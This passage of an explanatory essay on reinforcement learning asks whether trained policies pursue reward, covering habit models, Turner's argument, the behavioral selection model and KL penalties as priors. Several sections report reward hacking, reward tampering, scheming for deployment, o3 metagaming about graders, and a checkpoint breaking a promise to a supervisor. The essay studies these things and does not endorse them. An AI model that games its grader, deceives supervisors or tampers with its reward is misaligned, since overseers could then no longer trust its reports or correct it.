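Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward network with about 15,000 extra comparisons that marked the known patterns of exploitation as worse, but a new policy still raised its score, mostly through different patterns, while quality eventually declined. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a penalty on length made replies shorter, but the policy moved toward other features that the reward also favored by mistake. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward network had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and the policy kept apologizing until training broke down. Work by Gao and colleagues, reviewed in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), found that the gap between the score and true quality grows predictably with the amount of optimization.

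But a rising total score doesn't prove that each pattern increased the reward. The word "galactic" might have spread because it appeared alongside something else that the reward network scored highly. In the story task, the share of reasoning traces that mentioned the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%, although the reward network did not score the reasoning. Researchers have to measure individual features to find out how closely behavior follows reward.

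### Measuring the reward for each feature

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, studied a small Gemma model trained to argue about moral dilemmas. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to check that, in each one, no action could satisfy both duties. The model argued every dilemma from five ethical standpoints and wrote eight answers to each of the resulting 780 prompts.

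The model also judged its own answers. It compared every pair for overall quality of argument, once in each order, and a pair counted as a tie if the winner changed with the order. The training program converted these comparisons into a score for each answer, reduced the score if the answer was longer than the others, and then subtracted the average reward of the other seven answers. A KL penalty discouraged the model from moving far from its starting point.

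The model went through the prompts twice, so the researchers could compare its earlier and later answers to the same prompt. They tracked 101 features of style and layout and found 58 that changed in the same direction in the main training run and two variants. For each of these features, they calculated whether answers with more of it had earned a higher advantage than others in their group.

Half of the replicated features had a statistically significant association with reward, and 82% of those moved in the rewarded direction, compared with the roughly 50% expected if direction were unrelated to reward. Words of obligation such as "must" and "should" had the strongest positive association, and their use rose by about one standard deviation. But the 82% excludes the other half of the replicated features, which changed consistently without a detectable association with reward.

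The model increasingly used bullet points and echoed the scholarly persona that its prompt assigned, although both had a slightly negative association with reward. The study's data on length suggest an explanation other than value-free learning. After the length penalty, longer answers earned slightly less than shorter ones in the same group, yet the average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues note that the penalty only compares answers within a group, so it can't counteract growth that all eight answers share. The rewarded words of obligation also tended to occur in longer answers. A feature can therefore spread because it accompanies a rewarded one, without repetition strengthening it.

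In the main run, the model's higher-scoring answers tended to come with longer private reasoning, but the researchers blocked the reward-based updates from acting directly on the reasoning tokens, and the reasoning shrank from 392 to 265 words. In a variant without the block, it grew by 47%. Reasoning length thus followed the reward only when the updates could act on it directly.

The study's evidence is limited because each configuration had only one training run and the associations with reward are correlations. The judge shared the policy's parameters, so the reward could shift as the model learned. A higher score also did not mean better moral judgment, since accuracy on a separate test about the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The results support the claim that a policy tends to move toward what its reward favors, but many consistent changes had no clear reward of their own.

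### Committing too early to a worse action

A sampled update can also reproduce the habit rule's main weakness. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied natural policy gradient, a variant that adjusts each step for its effect on the policy's probabilities. For a softmax policy, this means dividing the update by the probability of the sampled action, which removes the slowdown that ordinary policy gradient undergoes as an action approaches certainty.

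In the simplest example from Chung and colleagues, one option gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the baseline is fixed at −1. Choosing the zero-reward option gives an advantage of 0 − (−1) = +1, so the policy becomes more likely to choose it again. They ran the example 100 times at each of three step sizes, and the policy settled on the zero-reward option in 5% of runs at the smallest, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. They also proved that the policy has a positive probability of choosing that option forever.

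They call this committal behavior, meaning that past actions are strengthened "regardless of their quality". They do not compare it with animal habits, but the resemblance is close. The update rule includes reward, but the baseline is so low that any choice counts as a success. The main difference from habit is that the better option is still strengthened more whenever the policy samples it.

A sensible-looking baseline can cause the same trouble as a baseline of −1, which few engineers would choose. In a problem with three options that gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the researchers used the baseline that makes the updates least noisy. This baseline can fall below 0.7, so the second-best option sometimes counts as a success, and some runs settled on it. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 guarantees convergence to the best option, though it makes the updates noisier.

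The policy's own average reward is a safer baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proved that natural policy gradient converges to the best policy when it uses this baseline. In the proof, the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive; the noise is unbounded with or without it.

Chung and colleagues proved that ordinary policy gradient converges in the two-option case, but found that a run with a negative baseline could still stay near the worse option for a long time. Here, premature commitment delays learning rather than determining the final result, but the delay still matters because training eventually stops.

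A language model experiment suggests that many baselines are harmless. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's baseline, the group's average reward, with either a fixed 0, so that only correct answers caused updates, or a fixed 1, so that only wrong answers did. On science questions, both versions reached accuracy similar to standard GRPO, whether training used 8 examples or 1,024. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because neither baseline is below the reward for a wrong answer, so neither version reinforces wrong answers.

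### When informative samples run out

Learning can also stop because every sampled action earns the same reward. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) show in *Zero Collapse* how a policy can reach this state after a promising start. Their program bid for advertising space in episodes of five auctions, against a rival that always bid 5. A bid above 5 won the auction, and higher bids cost more, so the best bids were just above 5, where a slightly lower bid would lose.

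The researchers started the program with bids around 10, so that it won from the beginning. They tested plain policy gradient and an actor-critic, which uses a second network's value estimates to guide its updates. At one learning rate, the actor-critic improved in all three runs, then fell to near-zero reward and stayed there for the rest of training.

The best bids are just above 5, which helps explain this. An update that lowers the bids slightly too far puts most of them below 5. If the program loses every auction in an episode, its total reward is zero. Plain policy gradient multiplies its update by that reward, so a batch of such episodes leaves the policy unchanged. A baseline can help while the program still wins occasionally. If it almost never wins, the baseline can still cause updates, but they don't consistently move the policy toward better bids.

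The losing bids persist because the program no longer receives the information that would move it away from them. They can therefore become entrenched without repetition reinforcing them.

The actor-critic's value estimates could worsen the problem. Near one collapse, Kumar and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with reference values computed largely by simulation. As a bid crossed the winning threshold, its reference value rose from about 10 to 15, but the critic's estimate fell from about 0 to −5. The updates followed the estimate and so favored losing bids. A value-based learner can therefore move away from reward when its value estimates are wrong.

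Limiting the size of each update kept plain policy gradient at high reward in all three runs at every setting tested, but some actor-critic runs still collapsed. A smoother output function also prevented collapse at some learning rates. So the failure depends partly on engineering choices, though the evidence comes from small networks in a single simulated market.

Language models face a similar problem on hard questions. When a model writes a group of G answers, each with probability p of being correct, the reward produces an update only if the group contains both right and wrong answers. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance of this as 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight answers, that is about 57% when p is 0.1, but only 0.8% when p is 0.001. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the questions with almost no chance of success the "dead zone". On its set of hard problems,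 standard GRPO solved only about 35% even with 16 attempts at each.

Engineers have long tried to keep policies trying rare actions. One method adds a bonus for policy entropy, which rewards varied actions but also changes which policy is optimal. In the two-action example, a bonus with weight 0.1 would make the ideal probability of B about 0.993 instead of 1. Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016) instead gave extra weight to sampled sequences whose reward was high relative to their probability, in *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-Appreciated Rewards*. Their method learned multi-digit addition from reward alone, which the standard methods they tested did not. But it still drew its samples from the current policy, so it couldn't strengthen a good sequence that was never sampled.

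### Which senses of reward tracking hold

The case is strongest for sense 1, that reward sets the direction of updates. Even this applies only to the part of the update that comes from reward, because a KL penalty or an entropy bonus also contributes to the update.

Proofs show that simple learners with unlimited training time end near the highest-reward policy (sense 2). For language models, the evidence shows only that scores rise, which is weaker because a policy can become very good at exploiting a reward network and still score far below the maximum.

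The counseling experiment provides some support for sense 3, that behavior changes when the reward does. Its penalties reduced several established patterns within a single training run but did not eliminate all of them.

None of this evidence establishes sense 4, that the agent pursues reward itself. Updates can make the model open with "Okay" more often even if it represents nothing about the network that scores its outputs.

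## The case that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal

The counseling model could learn to open with "Okay" without having a high score as its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward will usually not become a trained agent's main goal.

### Turner's argument

Turner imagines a robot learning to put trash in a trash can. A person presses a button whenever the robot succeeds, and each press triggers a training update. He proposes calling the reward a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" suggests something the robot must enjoy.

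Early in training, the network is processing the room in front of it, so the updates build rules about trash, such as reaching for any trash in the middle of the camera's view. They don't build rules about the button, because no such rule has helped to produce a success. Later, the robot may learn that the button causes the updates, but this doesn't give it a reason to press the button, because its decisions still come from rules about trash and pressing the button puts no trash in the can. If the robot can plan ahead, it even has a reason not to press it, because doing so would strengthen button-pressing, and a robot that presses buttons would collect less trash.

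Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022, because policy gradient methods do not do so in general. An update makes an action more likely in a given situation, but it need not do this by strengthening the computation that first produced the action. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because the computations that led to the robot's success are only a rough guide to what training will strengthen.

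One objection is that training selects policies for high reward, so it should produce policies that aim at reward. Turner replies that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects will score the same. He also points out that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures that care only about doing so.

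Convergence proofs don't support the objection, because they establish only that a policy earns the most reward (sense 2), which it can do without aiming at reward. The proofs also may not apply to real agents. Turner considers value iteration, which computes the value of every situation by repeatedly passing rewards back to the situations that lead to them. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, this method would eventually produce a policy of traveling there to take it. Real agents don't arrive at such a policy because they never try everything, and many would destroy themselves if they did.

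Turner later limited the essay's argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from sampled rewards without giving it a separate world model for planning. His definition of a reward optimizer concerns an agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward. He also expects generally intelligent agents to develop some weaker concern for reward alongside their main goals.

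### Reward can change a policy that does not want it

In both Turner's account and the habit model, an agent can keep taking an action without wanting its outcome. But in the habit model, an animal strengthens any action by repeating it, while in Turner's account, reward determines which actions training strengthens.

Training on reward changes a policy's behavior when the reward changes, while the habit rule alone does not. Suppose the robot has learned to put cans in a blue bin 90% of the time and a green bin 10% of the time, and nothing in its network represents reward. Its owner now gives a reward of 1 for the green bin and 0 for the blue one. The policy's average reward is 0.1, so with a step size of 1, the first exact gradient step raises the green bin's logit by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and lowers the blue bin's by the same amount. After eight steps, the robot is more likely to choose the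 green bin. The new reward has changed its behavior without being its goal.

So "reward is not the goal" does not by itself imply that past behavior is entrenched. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that the robot never tries the green bin or that a KL penalty holds it near its old policy.

Another possible premise is that the reward does not distinguish between two actions. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from an AI safety research group, shows that a head start then grows. Suppose two actions each give a reward of 1 and a third gives 0, and their probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The average reward is 0.3, so the exact gradient changes their logits by +0.14, +0.07 and −0.21. Both good actions gain, but the likelier one gains twice as much because the policy samples it twice as often. The gap between their logits grows at the rate

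(r − r̄) × (π₁ − π₂)

where r is the reward they share, r̄ is the policy's average reward, and π₁ and π₂ are their probabilities. This rate stays positive as long as the third action has any chance of occurring, so the likelier of the two good actions eventually takes over.

This resembles habit formation, because the more frequent of the two actions with the same reward became even more frequent. However, the third action was the most frequent at the start, and it became less frequent because its reward was below average. Repetition amplified only the difference in frequency between the two equally rewarded actions.

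When two solutions earn different rewards, the one a policy tries more often at first has a temporary advantage. Geodesic simulated a task with an honest solution that worked 80% of the time and a cheat that always worked. A policy that rarely cheated at first learned the honest solution, then turned to cheating as training continued. With small samples, chance early in training also affected which solution a run had reached when it stopped. Geodesic cautions that these simulations do not prove that language models behave the same way.

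### Turner's revisions and predictions

By 2025, language models often cheated on coding tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his 2022 essay. He replied in December 2025 that "reward hacking" covers two behaviors. In specification gaming, the system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing a program that contains the answers to its tests. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by rewriting the reward function to return the largest possible number. Turner thinks almost all known cases are specification gaming, which his essay's argument did not rule out.

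He also cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a Claude model gradually toward altering its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model altered it in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. This is good evidence that the training rarely led to tampering, but weaker evidence about motive, because a model that wanted reward might have missed the opportunity or avoided it for some other reason.

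Even frequent reward tampering would not prove that a model wants reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained models in four games with built-in loopholes, one of them involving reward tampering, and found that the models often learned to exploit the loopholes. If a model stumbles on tampering and earns reward for it, training will strengthen tampering like any other successful action. The model could come to tamper reliably without wanting reward. Turner also notes that an agent can optimize reward without tampering, and that researchers have no reliable way to test why a system took an action.

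Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments. In 2022 he thought that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it took hold early in training, when the agent would have learned nothing about reward. This may be true of a robot trained from scratch, but a language model learns about rewards and graders during pretraining. Its first samples in reinforcement learning can include reasoning about how to score well, and training can strengthen that reasoning if it succeeds. A model may also have learned the stereotype of the clever AI that always wants more reward, and may imitate it. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022.

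He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he has specified what would prove him wrong. Researchers would have to publish a case in which a system, across varied tasks, chose to get reward without doing the task more than 70% of the time when the alternative was to do the task without reward. The system would also have to interfere with the reward process, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving it. Standard reinforcement learning would have to cause this behavior, so the result would not count if the system had been explicitly instructed to maximize reward or shown demonstrations of doing so.

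Second, he predicts that even if such a case appears, nobody will show that it arose without the influence of stereotypes about AI. Reproducing the result in a model trained on no text about AI would refute this. So would showing that the behavior persists after those stereotypes are removed, or convincingly tracing it to reinforcement learning alone.

The predictions turn a dispute about motives into one about observable choices, but their test is strict. A model could do whatever it thought its grader wanted, however badly it did the task as a result, and still not count as having reward as its goal if it left the grading process alone.

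### When a trained agent does pursue reward

Critics of Turner point out that a training algorithm and the policy it produces can have different targets. Suppose a network with no inputs learns by policy gradient to choose the left of two levers, because only the left one gives a reward. If the reward moves to the right lever after training stops, the network keeps choosing left. But a network that receives its past choices and rewards as inputs, and is trained while the reward moves back and forth many times, can learn to switch levers after a few failures. It will keep doing so when its parameters are frozen.

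Both networks learned by a model-free method, but the second acquired its own procedure for finding reward. Its behavior changes with the reward (sense 3) even without further training. Turner's restriction to model-free training therefore can't rule out policies that respond to reward. The example is less informative about sense 4, because the network's entire task is to earn reward, so the task and the reward never conflict.

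Some planning systems pursue reward by design. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself, searches through possible moves and favors those with the highest predicted result plus an exploration bonus. Its reward is the result of the game, so it estimates future reward whenever it chooses a move. Turner also concedes that AIXI, a theoretical agent, explicitly maximizes reward, though he doubts developers will train anything like it.

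Even an agent that plans may not seek reward. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, had already complained that even experts "sloppily talk as if RL agents make plans" to maximize future reward. Turner quotes him and adds that the problem is often a mistaken belief, not just sloppy wording. A planner estimates how good each outcome would be and pursues the one it rates highest. Its estimates may have come from past rewards and still be wrong, like those of the critic that drove the bidding program toward losing bids.

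People are a mixed case. They plan, but many say they would refuse a machine that replaced their lives with perfect simulated pleasure. Yet Turner himself suspects that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

A comment on *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a hypothetical health agent to distinguish planning from tampering. The agent's reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It could plan to force the user to exercise, or to seize the computer that calculates its reward. Both plans require foresight, but only the second treats the reward process as part of the world to be changed. Evidence that an agent plans ahead therefore does not show whether it would tamper with its reward process.

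### Which motives training selects

Turner's reply about red objects leaves open which of several equally successful motives a policy will end up with. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats a motive as one kind of cognitive pattern, meaning a computation in the network that influences the network's actions. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence. In this model, a pattern gains influence to the extent that the actions it favors cause training to select it.

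They consider a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for writing code that a reward network scores highly. Three very different agents could earn the maximum reward. A reward-seeker tries to raise the total score. A schemer has a long-term aim, such as gaining power, and earns reward so that developers will deploy it. A third agent has several narrower drives, such as passing tests and writing code in the style that the reward network scores highly. Turner's trash robot is closest to this third agent. Because all three can earn the same reward, something other than the amount of reward must determine which one training produces.

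Mallen and Shlegeris think a patchwork of drives will sometimes lack one suited to a task, even though the network contains enough knowledge to work out what would score well. Training will then strengthen more general motives, such as reward-seeking. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one drive for each may be enough. The motive developers intended is also at a disadvantage whenever a flawed reward gives a higher score to something else.

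*Physics of RL* expresses the argument about generality in equations. It divides attempts at a task into those that include reasoning about reward and those that rely on skills specific to the task. Both kinds can eventually reach a perfect score, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. In the model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it is rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training has to be.

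The model's result depends largely on the assumptions that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also assumes that progress in either reward-seeking or the specific skills does not help the other, which *Physics of RL* acknowledges is probably unrealistic. Turner anticipated part of this in 2022, when he wrote that a broad curriculum might reinforce thinking about reward across many tasks, while each specialized skill was useful in only a few.

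The motives a policy starts with also matter. Geodesic simulated a policy with an aligned motive and a misaligned one that produced identical behavior in training but different behavior in new situations. Whichever motive was stronger at the start came to dominate. Training scores were the same in either case, so a developer looking only at reward could not have told the two outcomes apart.

Proponents of the selection argument acknowledge its limits. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models finish training without trying certain cheats that would earn high reward, so they stay closer to their pretrained behavior than selection alone would predict. An agent penalized early for a crude cheat may also never try a subtler version that would be rewarded. Such an agent is stuck because it hasn't explored, not because it has practiced the alternative. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral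 selection model* (2026) adds that the selection model omits reflection, which could lead a capable system to revise its motives.

### What reasoning about graders reveals

Researchers have since looked for signs of these motives in large language models. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied checkpoints, or saved versions, of its o3 reasoning model taken during reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the prompt's scenario, such as hidden tests.

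Metagaming became more common during this training, on both difficult engineering tasks and alignment tests. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase, because in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. OpenAI saw similar increases in more recent training runs.

More reasoning about reward did not always mean more misbehavior. In one test, the model answered questions privately about its interest in power and could then give a safety board different answers. Over training, it referred to reward and oversight more often, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. OpenAI concludes that one cannot read the reason for such actions directly from the chain of thought.

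Turner makes the same point about a model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward". The phrase may just mean "to do well", or the model may be repeating how AI systems talk in its training data. The model may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes reasoning so layered with guesses about what the testers want that it "permits nearly any interpretation". A more basic objection, in the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, is that any capable language model has to infer where its input came from, and sometimes the correct inference is that it came from a test.

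The absence of such reasoning is just as hard to interpret. Between the late checkpoint and the released version of o3, metagaming in the record-falsification task fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about graders. In samples of real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

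Evidence from a model's internal activity doesn't depend on what the model writes down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two such findings from Anthropic. A monitor that read the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. The second result is stronger because it shows that the representation influenced what the model did. Even so, a model could use information about a grader only to work out what a task requires. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by the same researchers, describes these results as evidence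 of grader awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They test for it by changing that belief and checking whether the model's behavior changes to match. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers, using a different set for each copy. In one set, OpenAI's automated grader preferred one coding style and another authority preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI system acting on them.

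The open disagreement between the grader and users is essential because, if the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might adopt it on the assumption that users wanted the same thing.

The researchers tested four o3 checkpoints on 14 sets of coding tasks that involved harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so they had not just become better at absorbing any new instruction. The trend toward the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

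Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could not finish its coding task without the tool. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Results on the record-falsification task were similar.

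The researchers changed one of the model's beliefs and its behavior changed with it, which is much better evidence of motive than the chain of thought. It does not show why the model follows the grader, because a model that valued approval for its own sake could act identically to one that wanted to avoid retraining. A reader of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* proposed that the idea of a grader comes from pretraining text about school, where students also try to guess what the marker wants. That could explain the idea's origin, but it less easily explains why the idea's influence grew during reinforcement learning.

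The measurement worked reasonably well on models with known preferences. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, and the test usually identified the right preference. But the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. On models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one case and from 2 to 15 in the other. The main weakness is that the o3 trend comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

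The o3 results do not refute Turner's prediction. Breaking the promise also completed the coding task, so the model did not have to choose between reward and the task. The model deceived a supervisor but did not interfere with the grader. One selected transcript comes closer to refuting the prediction. A user asked for an odd number, stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the late checkpoint answered 4. It chose reward over the task but did not interfere with the grading process, and a single transcript can't establish a rate above 70%.

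The results do weaken the broader claim that reward is not normally a policy's goal, and they suggest that o3's behavior is not like a habit. Højmark and colleagues do not compare their method with animal experiments, but it resembles the tests for habit in that it changes what the learner expects an action to achieve without rewarding any new action. Extra training made the mice's lever-pressing less sensitive to whether they wanted the food, whereas extra reinforcement learning made o3's behavior more sensitive to information about the grader in the documents.

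## The case that past behavior acts as a prior that reward adjusts

A language model enters reinforcement learning with ways of writing and reasoning that it learned in pretraining and fine-tuning, and many developers use a KL penalty to keep the model close to these. The fourth view is that this starting behavior acts as a prior, and reward makes some of it more likely and some less. The KL penalty gives this view an exact mathematical form, and a theory of why people repeat past behavior leads to almost the same formula.

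### The best policy under a KL penalty

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a policy π is from a reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / π_ref(a))

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for one action, weighted by how often π takes that action. The robot in the earlier example puts cans in a blue bin 90% of the time and a green bin 10% of the time. If training moves it to 50% for each, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The divergence would be zero if the robot had not changed. The order of the two policies matters, because swapping them gives about 0.37.

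Training with a KL penalty maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, so β is the price of moving away from the reference. The best policy is

π*(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this for the reward, π_ref cancels out and the whole objective becomes

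β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no policy does better than π*.

Suppose choosing the green bin now earns a reward 1 higher than choosing the blue bin. The robot's starting odds of choosing green are 1 to 9, and the formula multiplies them by exp(1/β). With β = 1, the factor is 2.72, and the probability of choosing green rises from 0.1 to 0.23. With β = 0.25, the factor is 54.6, and the probability rises to 0.86. If both choices earn the same reward, the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 0.1.

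Without a penalty, the probability of a rare action that earns more eventually approaches 1, though this may take a long time. With a penalty of β = 1, the robot's probability of choosing green settles at 0.23, and more training won't change that. The robot goes on choosing the blue bin 77% of the time even though it earns less there. The penalty entrenches the earlier behavior by design, so the policy does not track reward in sense 2. The policy still responds to a change of reward (sense 3), but β limits how much. For the green bin to reach 50%, its reward would have to exceed the blue bin's by β × ln 9, or about 2.2β.

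*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the reference policy gives a reply a probability of exactly zero, no reward can make the trained policy use it, because the penalty would be infinite. A softmax policy never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the obstacle is usually a tiny probability.

### The reward as evidence

Bayesian inference uses the same arithmetic to revise beliefs. Suppose a doctor thinks the probability that a patient has a disease is 0.1, and a test then gives a result that is 2.72 times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it. The doctor should raise the probability to 0.23.

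Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take this parallel literally. They treat the pretrained model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and training as an approximation of the posterior, or revised prior. The strength of the KL penalty, β, determines how much weight the evidence gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly says that a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update.

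The main argument for the Bayesian reading is that maximizing reward alone is the wrong objective for a language model. If one piece of text has the highest score, the policy with the highest average reward produces that text every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with better exploration or a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty for moving away from the original model prevents it, because the best policy then keeps some probability on everything the original model could write.

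Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximizing reward without the penalty degrades a model's writing, while a related method that is not reinforcement learning moves the model toward a target distribution and gives results comparable to those with the penalty. They conclude that the penalty, not the reward maximization, explains why the usual recipe works. This argument is less convincing for mathematics than for conversation, because a math problem may need only one good answer. They acknowledge a similar exception for tasks such as translation, although they think a full range of outputs is still useful there. They note that their theory does not yet explain why, in one set of experiments, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

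Reward is evidence only about what the trainer chose to score, whereas a doctor's test result is evidence about the patient. A flawed reward therefore produces a strong update in the wrong direction.

### Repetition as a way to save memory

Gershman reached nearly the same formula while trying to explain perseveration. If people want reward, why do they repeat past choices that don't bring more of it? Gershman (2020), in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity*, proposes that they are economizing. Acting differently in every situation requires information about the situation, and the brain can handle only so much. Policy complexity measures how much of this information an agent's choices carry, on average. It is zero for an agent that behaves the same way everywhere. An agent that maximizes reward minus β times its policy complexity will follow the rule

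π(a | s) ∝ P(a) × exp(Q(s, a)/β)

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in situation s, and P(a) is how often the agent takes that action across all situations. The agent's own average behavior has taken the place of the reference policy.

Suppose a rat hears a low tone on 80% of trials, when pressing the left lever gives a reward of 1, and a high tone on the other 20%, when pressing the right lever does. The wrong lever gives no reward. With β = 0.5, the best policy presses the left lever after 98% of low tones, but also after 53% of high tones. A policy that used exp(Q/β) without the prior would press the correct lever 88% of the time after either tone. Both policies are right on 88% of all trials, but the first uses about 0.19 bits of information per choice and the second about 0.32, because the first makes most of its mistakes after the rare tone.

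Gershman tested the theory on two existing datasets. The theory predicts how strongly people will favor their frequent actions, because the logarithm of P(a) should have a weight of exactly 1. When he let the weight vary, the estimated weight was close to 1 for most people. But people with the simplest policies earned less than was possible under the theory, so they were not making the best use of limited memory.

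Lai and Gershman (2024) later tested the theory directly in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*. They had 200 people learn which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one condition, a single key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second key that was just as reliable. A learner who cared only about reward would have no reason to prefer either key for those two pictures, but people preferred the shared one. They also relied more on their most frequent key when the time limit fell from two seconds to one, as the theory predicts if using information takes time.

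These effects are real but mostly modest, and most participants fell short of the best possible trade-off. In Collins's later analysis, adding policy compression did not reproduce people's errors, which is another reason not to treat policy compression as a complete account of repetition. Perseveration also need not be a good strategy in itself. Lebedeva and colleagues varied the strength of perseveration in a model fitted to mice and found that the mice's actual level earned close to the most reward, but only because the mice learned from reward poorly. Once the researchers improved the model's reward learning, perseveration gave no further benefit. Perseveration may therefore compensate for poor reward learning rather than save memory.

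Artificial agents can show the same trade-off. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents with simpler policies relied more on their average behavior and earned less reward in two small navigation tasks. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* compares networks with people on choices whose payoffs keep changing. The networks perseverated considerably more than the people did, possibly because this kept them from exploring too much.

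### A default policy that learns from behavior

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* that a prior built from past behavior helps both brains and machines cope with new tasks, which is a possible reason to build one besides memory limits. Their agent has two neural networks. A control network chooses actions, and a default network learns to imitate it. The control network incurs a KL penalty for differing from the default network. Noise in the default network's connections forces it to find simple patterns that work across many situations. Agents with this arrangement learned new tasks faster than agents without it, provided the tasks resembled earlier ones.

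The default network also behaved much like a habit system. In one simulation, the agent had to go to whichever of two places a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one place more often than the other. Without the control network, the agent went to the more frequent place regardless of the cue. In a task with two options and drifting rewards, the full agent tended to repeat its past choices whether or not they had been rewarded, as rats do, while an agent trained only on reward did not.

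As psychologists would expect, the longer the agent had trained with a rewarded lever, the more slowly it stopped pressing once rewards no longer depended on the press (contingency degradation). During training, reward led the control network to favor the lever, and the default network gradually copied it. After the change, the penalty pulled the control network back toward pressing. Removing the default network weakened this effect.

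Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced general patterns rather than exact measurements, and some of their other results needed carefully chosen settings. Still, their model shows how a prior can form from rewarded behavior and later work against the reward. Unlike the 2019 habit model, which Miller also helped develop, this one gives the prior a purpose. The prior speeds up learning when new tasks resemble old ones and is a drawback only when they don't.

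### Fixed and moving anchors

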